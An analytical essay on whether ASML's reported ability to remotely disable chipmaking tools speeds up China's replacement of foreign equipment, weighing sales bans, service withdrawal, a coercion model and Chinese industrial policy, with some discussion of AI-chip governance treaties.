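# Whether Remote Kill Switches in Chipmaking Tools Speed Up Domestic Replacements

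## Chipmaking tools and what their makers can switch off

A remote kill switch lets the maker of a chipmaking tool stop it from a distance after a customer has installed it. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these tools, could do this to machines in Taiwan if China invaded the island. Such a switch might deter a state from seizing or misusing a chip factory. It might also defeat its purpose, because a state that knows a foreign company can stop its machines has a reason to build its own tools. The strength of that reason depends partly on what the tools do, how much they rely on their makers once installed, and what a supplier can already take away without a switch.

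### How a fab works and who equips it

A chip factory, or fab, turns blank discs of silicon called wafers into chips by building up patterned layers. For each layer, a deposition tool lays a thin film of material on the wafer, and another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography tool, or scanner, projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist, and a developer washes part of it away to leave the pattern. An etcher then cuts the pattern into the film beneath. Cleaning tools strip off leftover resist and stray particles, and inspection tools look for defects and for misalignment with the layer below. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times, and a fault at almost any step can ruin the wafer.

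Lithography limits how fine a chip's patterns can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners for advanced work use 193-nanometer light, and the immersion models sharpen the image by printing through a film of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5-nanometer light. A fab without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by multi-patterning, which splits one layer's pattern across several DUV exposures, but this takes more steps and spoils more wafers. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) describes how Chinese chipmakers are pushing this method.

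Few companies make the machines. Only ASML makes EUV scanners. Nikon of Japan, like ASML, builds immersion DUV scanners, but it cannot get them into advanced fabs, according to *Lithography War* (2026) by @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the trade. The leading firms in deposition, etching and inspection are mostly American and Japanese, among them Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. *The Chip-Making Machine at the Center of Chinese Dual-Use Concerns*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the United States, the Netherlands and Japan as jointly controlling the industry's chokepoints. China also has toolmakers, but their strength varies. War on the Rocks reported that the etching firm AMEC had sent tools to TSMC, Samsung and Intel while the country's leading lithography company was still hoping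 to unveil a scanner for 28-nanometer chips.

A fab needs outside help to run one of these machines. An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and, as Liu notes, needs extensive installation, calibration and service. Downtime is also very expensive. Christian Casar of TRUMPF, the German firm that makes the lasers for EUV scanners, says that a chip takes several weeks to produce, that the smallest change in the process can leave it useless, and that fabs therefore run around the clock all year. ASML also relies on its own suppliers to help service the scanners. TRUMPF trains ASML's engineers to do over 95% of the service work on its components themselves, offers them telephone help within 30 minutes for the rest, and keeps a warehouse of parts near ASML.

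A 2020 change in how ASML planned spare parts and service tools for all its machines in customers' fabs gives a sense of what this support is worth. According to *Increasing Chip Availability Through a New After-Sales Service Supply Concept at ASML* (2022), the number of extremely long stoppages fell by 20%, a gain of about €1.5 billion a year to the chip industry. The gain came from better logistics alone, while ASML fully supported the machines throughout.

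Software also ties customers to the vendor. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) quotes ASML's website, which describes embedded software of "millions of lines of code" that "steers and controls" each of the company's lithography systems.

### Three ways to take capability away

Press coverage often runs together three different things that a supplier, or the government above it, can do.

| Cut-off | What the supplier does | Tools affected | How fast it bites |
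|---|---|---|---|
| Sales ban | Stops shipping new tools | New tools only | Over years, as fabs fail to expand or upgrade |
| Service withdrawal | Stops maintenance, repairs, updates and spare parts | Installed tools | Gradually, as parts wear out; probably much faster for EUV than for DUV |
| Remote disablement | Stops a tool from a distance | Installed tools that the maker can still reach | At once, if it works as reported |

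Governments have used only one of the three, sales bans, on a large scale against China's lithography supply. US rules have kept ASML from selling EUV scanners there since 2019 (Fortune, *US widens chip controls leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines*, 2024). The Dutch government later extended the restrictions to the best immersion DUV models. ASML announced on 1 January 2024 that the government had partly revoked its licence to ship two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of customers in China (*Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024).

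The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted in December 2025 that these bans kept only the most advanced immersion scanners from all of China. Less advanced ones were off limits only to named Chinese firms, and even those firms could keep using scanners they had already bought. Chinese buyers took 70% of the immersion systems that ASML sold in 2024 (CNAS 2025), so China's installed base kept growing while the rules tightened. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) judge in *The Lithography Loophole* that China's several hundred DUV machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026, which Huawei will package into AI accelerators.

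Withdrawing service would affect machines already installed in China, and Washington has sought this for years. Fortune reported in April 2024 that the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese firms had bought before the Dutch controls took effect. That August, *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would not renew ASML's licences to maintain and supply parts for its top immersion scanners in China when they expired at the end of the year. Evertiq, a trade news site, expected serious disruption to the most advanced production lines at SMIC, the leading Chinese contract chipmaker. *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that the scanners might be inoperable the next year.

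Events have not tested those forecasts. In late November 2026 an end to servicing was still only under discussion, according to *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news service 快科技. The current proposal is the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would ban the sale of all immersion scanners to China and, in the Senate's version, end their servicing too. Congress was then debating whether to attach it to the annual defense bill, and the Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands was working to stop it, as 观察者网's *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026) reports.

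ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, disputes that withdrawing service would stop the Chinese fleet. At an event held by the news outlet Semafor in November 2026, he predicted that someone else would start servicing the scanners under another brand as soon as ASML left. He said this had already happened to other vendors' tools and that the fabs were still running. The remarks appear in 王 (2026), *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*. Fouquet has a financial interest in the Chinese market, since China supplied 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025 and service contracts are a steadier income than sales. He also named no vendor, and an etcher is probably easier to keep running than a scanner. Still, he was pointing to cases, whereas the 2024 warnings were guesses about an event that had not occurred. For DUV tools, a slow and partial decline looks more likely than a sudden halt.

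People familiar with EUV tools told Bloomberg that the machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. A switch would therefore mainly stop an EUV scanner sooner than withdrawing service would. A working switch would make a much bigger difference on a DUV scanner, which might run for years after someone else took it over.

The two measures can also conflict. According to NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024), ASML would shut the machines down through the same channel it uses for servicing and updates. If so, a vendor that ends its service contracts may also lose the switch, because the engineers who take over have a strong reason to cut its connection. A supplier state that wanted to keep the switch would probably have to let its companies continue servicing the tools.

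### What is publicly known about the switch

Almost everything published about remote disablement goes back to Bloomberg's story of 21 May 2024, which the Bangkok Post carried at length. US officials had privately asked what would happen to Taiwan's chip industry in an invasion. Two anonymous sources said that when the Dutch government raised the threat of an invasion with ASML, the company reassured officials that it could remotely disable the machines of its Taiwanese client TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. The Netherlands had also simulated an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry all declined to comment. The closest on-the-record statement came from Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time, who had told CNN the previous September that a military invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable", without saying how.

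Bloomberg's account covers only the EUV line. It says that ASML can force a shut-off as part of regular servicing and updates, but gives no further detail on the mechanism. TNW wrote that the shutdown could come through software updates and speculated that a kill switch in ASML's code was "not unlikely". Data Center Dynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC's EUV machines* reported that ASML added the switch during servicing, which Bloomberg had not said, but acknowledged that nobody had disclosed details of how the shutdown would work. ASML would not discuss a kill switch with The Register and confirmed only that its equipment, like most machinery in a fab, needs a lot of maintenance.

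No technical description has appeared since, so it is unclear whether a shutdown would lock the software, damage the hardware or withhold some authorization the machine needs, and whether a skilled operator could reverse it. It is also unclear whether the method needs the fab's cooperation. TSMC would presumably cooperate, since it would have its own reasons to deny an invader a working plant. ASML also offers some customers joint service contracts, under which firms like TSMC do part of the routine maintenance and have access to the machines' systems. A fab whose government had ordered it to keep producing would be much harder to shut down, because its engineers could disconnect the tools from outside networks and refuse updates.

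China's own fabs have no known EUV scanners, so none of this applies to them. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that Washington believed one might be operating there, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026). ASML denied ever shipping an EUV system, or components specifically designed for one, to China. Company records that later reached the press list 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, with none in mainland China, according to 驱动之家's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). ASML CEO Fouquet added that the company knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running.

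China's advanced fabs use DUV machines. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) puts the number available for advanced chipmaking at 343, close to @lithos_graphein's estimate of about 350 immersion scanners. Nobody has publicly established whether ASML can disable these machines remotely. Fouquet came closest to addressing the question in November 2026, when he said that servicing lets ASML know the true condition of its tools and that it would lose "control" of them if it left its Chinese customers' fabs. In context, "control" seems to mean the knowledge and influence that come from having engineers on site, and Fouquet neither claimed nor denied that ASML could switch anything off. @lithos_graphein adds that the scanners generate machine data that the fabs cannot see. Privileged access to data makes a remote shut-off easier to imagine, but it is not evidence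 that one exists.

### AI agreements and the question of replacement

Advanced AI chips come only from fabs with these tools, so the tools matter to proposals for limiting AI by international agreement. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would put AI chips and the capacity to make them under international supervision, on the reasoning that even one breakout would be unacceptable. In a fab-level breakout, a state leaves or breaks the agreement and quickly starts making prohibited chips. A sales ban would come too late to stop a state that already had the machines, and withdrawing service might take years to have much effect. Remote disablement could in principle work fast enough, and a state that expected it might not attempt the breakout. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey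 of 20 technical mechanisms for governing AI hardware, rates restrictions on chipmaking equipment as deployable now. It considers remote disablement only for the chips themselves and finds that the main obstacle is political, because many states would refuse to let anyone have that much leverage over them. The same objection applies to tools, but a state that refuses can also try to make its own.

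One view is that a buyer state will replace chipmaking tools sooner if it knows they can be disabled remotely. The argument is that a kill switch threatens a fab's existing production, whereas a sales ban threatens its growth, and that no government will leave existing production under foreign control for longer than it must. If this is right, news of the switch should have prompted a response beyond the response to export controls.

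Others would answer that the switch adds little to China's incentive to build its own tools. By May 2024, China had been under sales bans for five years and was already facing the loss of service, so it had enough reason to build them whether or not ASML could turn its machines off. In that case, the pace and direction of China's equipment program should look much the same before and after the Bloomberg story.

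Kill switches might instead slow domestic replacement. A government may allow the export of a tool it can disable when it would otherwise forbid the sale, and a fab that can buy a good foreign scanner has less reason to put up with a poor domestic one. Fouquet makes a similar argument about older DUV models, though he doesn't mention switches. He says a country with no hope of buying will put two or three times the effort into developing its own. If he is right, a controllable export should be compared with the ban that would have taken its place.

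## The case that a known kill switch speeds up replacement

A buyer that distrusts a foreign supplier can normally take precautions short of replacing it. A fab that fears a sales ban can buy extra machines in advance, and one that fears losing service can stock up on spare parts and train its own engineers. Neither precaution helps if the toolmaker can stop the machines remotely. Extra machines from the same toolmaker even add to the danger, because the fab then has more production to lose. A government that learns of a kill switch may therefore want domestic tools more urgently than it would under export controls alone.

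### From a known switch to a dispensable tool

According to this argument, a government that learns a foreign company can remotely stop the tools in its country's fabs will expect larger losses, because a cut-off seems more likely and would halt production of chips the fabs already make. It responds by subsidizing domestic toolmakers and ordering fabs to buy from them. The orders matter as much as the money because a tool that does well in a demonstration may drift or break down when it runs day and night, and its maker can find out why only by seeing it work in a real fab. Each fab that puts up with an immature tool helps improve the next version for the others. Eventually the domestic tools are good enough for the fabs to carry on without the foreign ones, which makes the kill switch much less of a threat.

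Fabs are reluctant to play this part because a poor tool ruins wafers. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that export controls overcame this reluctance in China. For decades, they write, Beijing pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but the results were disappointing because foreign chips were generally better. State support for toolmakers from 2014 onward ran into the same problem, as few fabs wanted their machines. The controls that the United States and its allies introduced from 2022 gave customers their own reason to cooperate, because they might lose their foreign suppliers or have to rely on smugglers. In their view, the controls aligned Chinese customers' purchases with Chinese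 suppliers' production plans.

State orders also pushed Chinese companies toward domestic suppliers. The government has reportedly told them to buy domestic chips and tools even where foreign ones are more advanced, and in 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Shivakumar and colleagues also cite an earlier CSIS study from 2025 that found Chinese chipmakers were designing American equipment out of their production lines. American toolmakers' sales in China were still rising because the industry there was growing so fast, but the toolmakers told CSIS that sales would have grown much faster without this shift. According to CSIS, domestic firms' share of the Chinese tool market rose from 10–15% before the controls tightened to 35% in 2025.

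It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive data on the pace of replacement are lacking, and they infer the effect of the controls largely from timing. For older chips, they also credit government orders and better domestic products, both of which could have raised sales without any controls. They think the gains in tools probably came at mature nodes, and they find the most dramatic progress in etching and deposition, whereas the reported kill switch is in scanners. Their account is most convincing on the role of customers. Between 2014 and 2021, Chinese toolmakers had plenty of state support but few willing buyers, and they made little progress.

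### When a replacement program is worth its cost

A domestic replacement program is worth its yearly cost, C, when C is less than p × L, where p is the yearly chance of a cut-off and L is the loss the program would avert if one came. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance is 5% a year and the program would avert a loss of $100 billion. The government can then justify spending up to $5 billion a year. If news of a kill switch raises the chance to 7%, the government can justify up to $7 billion a year.

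A kill switch may also raise L, the averted loss, because it puts existing production at risk as well as growth. If L rises from $100 billion to $150 billion and the chance stays at 5%, the ceiling on spending rises from $5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. If the chance also rises to 7%, the ceiling is $10.5 billion. On these figures, news of the switch would more than double the spending a government could justify, even if nobody had used it.

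The buyer's own estimate of p is what counts here, and Chinese officials have had reasons to raise theirs. The Entity List is the US government's list of foreign organizations that American companies need a licence to supply. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, Washington added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year from 2014 to 2018 and 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Many were listed for helping Russia get around export controls, so the figures probably overstate how much the risk to an ordinary fab grew. They still show that Chinese companies already had good reason to expect trouble when the news about ASML's switch came out.

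The same rule can show how likely a cut-off would have to be to justify a given level of spending. Shivakumar and colleagues cite an estimate of $150 billion in Chinese public funding for the chip industry since 2014, or $12–13 billion a year. If this were purely insurance against a loss of $100 billion, it would make sense only with a yearly chance of a cut-off above 12%. But Beijing also wants the jobs, exports and technology, so we can't infer from its spending how likely it thinks a cut-off is.

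The rule favors a replacement program less than it first appears to, because a fab needs every step in the process. A country that replaces its foreign etchers and deposition tools but still relies on ASML's scanners would bear most of the loss if a kill switch disabled those scanners. Averting most of that loss would require a lithography program, which is the hardest kind. If kill switches drive replacement, one would expect governments to move money toward the tools that have them.

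A small rise in the perceived risk may justify a program that is close to succeeding, but it does much less to justify one that has barely started. Suppose that a lithography program costs $5 billion a year and takes ten years to produce a usable scanner. The government will have spent $50 billion before it gets any protection. If the program then averts an expected $7 billion a year and still costs $5 billion to run, the government needs another 25 years to recover the $50 billion, ignoring interest. At the original 5% chance, it never recovers the money.

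A government might also have a cheaper defense, such as ordering its fabs to take their scanners offline or paying engineers to find and remove the switch. If this works, replacement can prevent only the loss that remains. The lack of public information about the switch strengthens the case for replacement, because a government that does not know how a shutdown works cannot be confident that it has blocked one.

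The chance of a cut-off, p, depends partly on what the buyer plans to do. ASML's reported switch is meant for use if Taiwan is invaded, and a switch under an AI treaty would be meant for use if a state broke out of the treaty. A government that intends neither can assume p is fairly low, while one that wants to keep those options open should assume it is much higher. News of a switch would then give the states it is supposed to restrain the strongest push toward replacement. Sharing control of the switch might reduce p for everyone else, because no single rival could use it. Ansari describes a similar proposal for AI chips, under which certain operations would need the approval of all or most of a group of governments.

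### Why a state would build before anyone threatens it

The decision rule includes only cut-offs that happen. A government may instead give in to a threat, which keeps its tools running but still leaves it worse off. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) presents a formal model in which this loss is central to why countries try to become less dependent on powerful ones. The model's "hegemon" is a country that controls inputs other countries need and can threaten to withhold them.

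In the model, each government first sets taxes, subsidies and limits on what its own firms buy, and it cannot change them later. The hegemon then makes foreign firms a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They lose access to its inputs unless they do something costly that it wants, such as paying it money or using less of a rival product. Finally, the firms produce with whatever inputs they still have.

A firm that accepts gets what economists call its inside option, which is production with every input, minus the cost of the demand. A firm that refuses gets its outside option, which is production without the hegemon's inputs but also without the demand. It accepts only if

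V − T ≥ V₀,

where V is its profit with the hegemon's inputs, T is the cost of meeting the demand, and V₀ is its profit without those inputs. This is the participation constraint. The hegemon raises T until the two sides are equal, so the firm is left with exactly V₀, however valuable the foreign input is. A government that foresees this gains nothing by increasing V. It can help its firms only by raising V₀, and it has to do so at the beginning, because it will not have time to build an alternative once the hegemon has cut its firms off.

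By the same reasoning, a switch might provoke a stronger reaction than a sales ban. In the table, a country's fabs earn 10 a year with full access to foreign tools. The numbers are illustrative and exclude the cost of developing domestic tools.

| Threat | Domestic tools ready? | What the fabs earn if the country refuses | Most the supplier can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales ban | No | 8 | 2 |
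| Sales ban | Yes | 9 | 1 |
| Remote disablement | No | 3 | 7 |
| Remote disablement | Yes | 7 | 3 |

Having domestic tools ready is worth 4 a year to the country under remote disablement, but only 1 under a sales ban, because a ban lets the fabs keep their old machines. A kill switch that is more effective as a threat therefore also makes domestic replacements more valuable.

Firms would not build enough of the alternative by themselves. In the basic version of the model, which covers financial services, a domestic service becomes more productive as more firms in the country use it, but each firm is too small to consider how its own purchases help the others. The government corrects this with a subsidy equal to ξ/(1 + ξ) of the price, where ξ measures how strongly productivity rises with use. If ξ is 0.25, the subsidy is 20%.

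Clayton and colleagues find that the government would subsidize the home alternative at the same rate even if there were no hegemon. The threat leads the government to restrict the foreign input as well. In the basic version of the model, the government bans that input outright, because the hegemon would take all the gains from using it and every purchase of it draws business away from the home alternative. Total subsidy spending still grows, because the same rate applies to more purchases. Clayton and colleagues regard a complete ban as an extreme result, and in their general model governments only lean toward one.

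After Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to China, the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid American chips unless absolutely necessary and was reportedly planning to cap imports, according to Shivakumar and colleagues. If the threat of a kill switch has sped up the replacement of foreign chipmaking tools, the evidence may likewise appear in purchasing rules before it appears in subsidy rates.

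In an appendix, Clayton and colleagues model a hegemon that pressures a government instead of firms and demands a political act instead of money. This is closer to the case of chipmaking tools, where the demand might be to call off an invasion or keep to an AI agreement. The government first divides its resources between a specialized process that needs the foreign input and a self-sufficient one that does not. The hegemon can then demand concessions up to the country's gain from the foreign input, divided by how much the government dislikes each unit of concession. Because it always demands this maximum, specializing leaves the country no better off, and the government puts everything into self-sufficient production. A hegemon that cares a great deal about the concession has a reason to sell its input below cost to keep the country dependent, but the outcome is the same because it would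 take back the benefit of the low price through a larger demand.

### What carries over to chipmaking tools

The order of moves carries over easily, because a country that loses its scanners cannot develop new ones in the following months and has to start while the foreign machines are still running. The effect of scale probably carries over too, since one fab's experience with a domestic tool improves the tool for other fabs. The result depends on this effect of scale. When Clayton and colleagues remove both the gains from wider use and any effect on prices, the government can no longer improve its firms' outside option, so its best policy is to do nothing.

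A switch also makes a chipmaking tool more like the financial services in the model. A bank that loses access to a payment network loses the service at once, whereas a fab under a sales ban keeps its machines. If the maker can stop those machines, the fab can use them only as long as the maker allows. The model therefore describes remote disablement better than it describes the sales bans that China has faced. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), the same three economists show that a hegemon does best to threaten as many relationships as it can at once, so a shutdown would probably come with a sales ban and an end to servicing.

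Other parts of the financial setting fit chipmaking tools less well. A payment network becomes more useful to each bank as more banks around the world join it, and one country's exit can encourage others to leave. A fab doesn't benefit as directly when fabs abroad buy the same scanner, although a larger market does help ASML pay for research. The model also has a single hegemon with full control over its inputs, while Washington lacks full control over ASML's scanners and has to persuade the Dutch government first. A threat that depends on two governments agreeing is less believable, which weakens the reason to prepare for it.

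The biggest difference is probably the time it takes to build a replacement. Clayton and colleagues assume that each country has a domestic alternative its firms can use as soon as they choose to, and they leave the time needed to build one to later research. Their favorite example is again financial. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), written for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, recounts that Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after it invaded Crimea in 2014, which helped to weaken the effect of the 2022 sanctions. Russia had eight years, and a domestic payment system is much easier to build than an immersion scanner. A country that needs longer remains exposed while it builds, and a supplier that sees its leverage fading has a reason to use that leverage early.

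Finally, every government in the model knows from the outset what the hegemon can do, so the comparison is between a world with coercion and a world without it. The model gives good grounds for thinking that a state under threat will try to become self-sufficient, but it can't be used to estimate how much further a state that already expects coercion will go when it learns about a kill switch.

### From sales bans to switches

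The idea that restrictions encourage replacement is common in writing on AI policy. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), warn that keeping AI chips from China strengthens its economic incentive to build a supply chain free of the United States. They expect this to be extremely difficult, but success would make it harder for governments to govern AI by controlling computing hardware. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield similarly expects a proposed treaty to stop the spread of advanced chips to encourage smuggling, ways of training AI with less computing power, and domestic supply chains. Only the last of these is replacement, so a stronger incentive to escape controls need not become an equally strong push to build tools. Ansari quotes Belfield's judgment that Chinese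 self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away".

Ansari reports that Yoon and colleagues (2026), in a game-theoretic model of export controls, find that overly strict controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while overly lenient ones let evasion continue. In the model, controls work best between these extremes, where governments calibrate enforcement carefully and companies can bear the cost of complying. A kill switch is hard to place on this scale because the government is lenient when it allows the sale, but disabling the tool in a crisis could be stricter than any sales ban. Whether the buyer speeds up its own innovation, as the model predicts under overly strict controls, depends on whether it responds more to having the tool or to the risk of losing it.

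Nearly all the evidence for acceleration comes from sales bans. The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) argued that controls gave China an incentive to develop its own technology, but it was published three months before Bloomberg reported on ASML's switch. Shivakumar and colleagues also write about sales bans. Supporters of the acceleration view can extend the argument to switches, and the model gives them some reason to, but this is an inference.

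Sales bans are doubtful evidence that a known kill switch speeds up replacement, because a ban also takes away the product customers would have preferred. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a Washington think tank, argues that American chip controls have given Chinese companies both a stronger incentive to replace US suppliers and a "greater market opportunity" to do so. A kill switch adds to the incentive but leaves the foreign product on sale. Yet ITIF praises the Biden administration for getting Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the most advanced chipmaking tools, and wants those limits kept, perhaps because the tools are much harder to copy than chips.

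Unlike a ban, a kill switch leaves foreign scanners on the market. A Chinese toolmaker would still have to compete with ASML for every order, so it would get less of the production experience it needs to improve. A switch would speed up replacement as much as a ban only if fabs were frightened enough to turn down a better machine they could still buy, or if the government made them turn it down.

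## The case that a kill switch adds little to a push already under way

When Bloomberg reported on ASML's switch in May 2024, the Chinese government had been working to reduce its dependence on foreign technology for at least 18 years. It had set targets for domestic chipmaking tools, including scanners, and had a state fund that could invest in their makers. Even without a switch, Chinese fabs had reason to worry about losing the use of their foreign tools, because those tools depend on their manufacturers for service. On this view, the news should have changed little, and a fab that worries about a switch has easier remedies than replacing its scanner with a domestic one.

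### A goal older than the controls

In February 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for science and technology up to 2020. It aimed to cut the country's reliance on foreign technology to 30% or less, according to Xinhua's *China maps out plan for science development* (2006). Under the plan, the government started large state research programs called megaprojects. One of them revived state support for chip fabrication, which an earlier government had ended. Naughton (2021) writes that this support returned with more resources than ever. The office that organized the ten civilian megaprojects from day to day had only five employees.

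The megaproject for chipmaking technology, Project 02, began in 2008. It backed SMEE, China's main lithography firm, and helped coordinate its suppliers, according to Paul Triolo's *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* (2024). Larger sums followed in September 2014, when the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the Big Fund) to buy stakes in chip companies. Its mandate put manufacturing first but also covered equipment and materials, as Triolo notes in *Innovation under Pressure* (2026). In 2015 the fund invested in the etching firm AMEC.

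The most detailed goals came that September, in the State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into Manufacturing Superpower's *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015). A vice premier led the committee, which advised the government on Made in China 2025, an industrial plan covering ten sectors. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, gives the targets for chipmaking tools as follows:

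- by 2020, Chinese firms would supply 50% of process equipment for 90- to 32-nanometer chips;
- by 2020, they would supply 50% of 90-nanometer lithography machines;
- by 2025, they would supply 30% of process equipment for 20- to 14-nanometer chips (CSET's translation of the roadmap has 50%);
- by 2025, China would produce its own immersion DUV scanners;
- by 2030, it would produce its own EUV scanners.

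Progress has been slower than this. Chinese firms still supplied only 16% of the country's chipmaking equipment in late 2024, according to *Made in China 2025*, a staff paper by Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025) for a commission that advises the US Congress. A domestic immersion scanner reached low-volume production only in 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports. Still, Chinese planners wanted a substitute for ASML's scanners more than eight years before anyone reported that ASML could switch its machines off.

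Allen argues from this history that American export controls did not cause China's drive to replace foreign chipmaking tools. The drive was official policy before April 2018, when Washington barred sales of American-designed chips to the telecoms firm ZTE. Since at least 2002, the US had also had a policy of selling China older tools and keeping the most advanced ones for trusted allies, so Chinese planners could never count on getting the best foreign machines. Allen concludes that no change in US or allied policy would persuade China to give up the goal.

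To illustrate this, Allen imagines the United States offering to sell China as many nuclear submarines as it wants. China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards, because it would not trust the offer to last. The analogy fits China's goal of making its own chipmaking tools better than it fits the pace of replacement, because chipmakers can delay adopting a poor domestic tool, while a navy has to use whatever its government builds.

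### Wanting domestic tools and being able to make them

Allen accepts that the controls made the Chinese government and Chinese companies keener on domestic tools. He also notes that the memory chipmaker YMTC began designing out American equipment in 2019, before any significant controls applied to it. But he argues that a stronger desire to replace foreign tools does not necessarily speed up replacement, which also depends on the ability to make good domestic tools.

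Funding can quickly exceed what toolmakers are able to use well. Suppose Chinese toolmakers can usefully spend $8 billion a year and the government already offers $10 billion. News of a kill switch might persuade it to offer $12 billion, but the extra $2 billion would not improve their tools. CSET judged in 2021 that Chinese toolmakers probably had access to more funding than the young industry could use efficiently. It also found that they needed things subsidies could not quickly buy, including specialized components and the practical know-how of engineers who had worked for the leading foreign firms. About 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for such firms abroad, and few returned.

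Differences between types of tool also suggest that China's ability to build a tool matters more than its desire to replace foreign ones. Allen, drawing on an analysis by Bernstein Research, argues that the complexity of each part of the chip industry predicts China's progress better than the severity of export controls does. By Yole Group's count, Chinese firms supplied over 30% of the deposition and etching tools bought in China in 2025 but less than 5% of the lithography tools, although all three types were goals in the 2015 roadmap.

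Allen's data on research spending are harder to interpret. Spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers has grown very fast since 2015, both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly since 2021. He suggests that by 2022 the desire for domestic tools and the capacity to absorb more investment were already close to their maximum, while the new controls made foreign help harder to get. He also considers that fabs may have bought fewer domestic tools because they were rushing to buy foreign ones before the next round of controls. Growth rates also tend to fall as companies get bigger, whatever foreign governments do. The data leave out SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which do not publish such figures, so the data can't show whether the effort on lithography, where a switch would matter, had reached its limit.

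Allen's distinction is a problem for the view that a switch adds little. In his account, the controls of 2018 to 2020 made China keener on domestic tools while its toolmakers could still buy foreign components and hire foreign experts. The controls of 2022 and 2023 took much of that help away. A kill switch resembles the earlier controls because it gives a country a reason to replace foreign tools without making replacement any harder. If Chinese fabs and officials could still have become more eager in 2024, news of the switch might have sped up replacement. The argument that a switch adds little because China had long wanted to replace foreign tools therefore holds only if fabs and officials were already about as eager as they could be.

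### What a switch adds to the loss of service

The second reason to expect a switch to add little is that tools fail without service anyway. Suppose that a country needs four years, or 208 weeks, to replace its foreign tools, and that the supplier acts on the first day. If the supplier uses a switch that works and keeps the tools off, the fabs lose 208 weeks of output. If it only withdraws service and output declines steadily to nothing over 26 weeks, the fabs still produce the equivalent of 13 normal weeks during the decline, so they lose 195 weeks. The switch therefore increases the loss by about 7%.

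The result is very different if local engineers can keep the tools running at 70% of normal output. Losing service then reduces the fabs' output by 30% over 208 weeks, which equals about 62 weeks of normal production. A switch reduces it by more than three times as much.

| What happens without the maker's service | Output lost without service | Output lost to a switch | Extra loss from the switch |
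|---|---|---|---|
| Output falls steadily to nothing in 26 weeks | 195 weeks | 208 weeks | 7% |
| Output falls steadily to nothing in 52 weeks | 182 weeks | 208 weeks | 14% |
| Local engineers hold output at 70% | 62 weeks | 208 weeks | 233% |

These losses help determine whether a replacement program is worth its cost. If the supplier is equally likely to use either measure and replacement would prevent the whole loss, a government that expects its tools to fail within 26 weeks can justify only 7% more spending after it learns of a switch. One that expects its engineers to hold output at 70% can justify more than three times as much. Learning of a kill switch therefore strengthens the case for replacement most in countries with good local service.

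China may be such a country, at least for DUV tools. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts expect the tools to be inoperable within a year of losing service, which would put China near the second row of the table. But it also says that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire Chinese engineers to service their machines in China, and that these engineers would stay, probably for higher pay, if their employers left. Spare parts would be a bigger problem. The laser that produces a DUV scanner's light wears out, and the replacement usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply one, and unauthorized parts are common in the industry.

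Other assessments are less optimistic about local service. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* says outside firms are unlikely to be able to fully replace the toolmakers' precision parts, software and process settings. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* predicts that production capacity at China's two main memory chipmakers would fall if ASML's servicing or sales ended abruptly. Neither predicts a complete halt, though, and Triolo notes that YMTC has worked without American servicing since 2022. YMTC's experience is weak evidence about scanners, because American firms do not make them. For China's immersion scanners, the truth probably lies between the second and third rows, but nobody has measured where.

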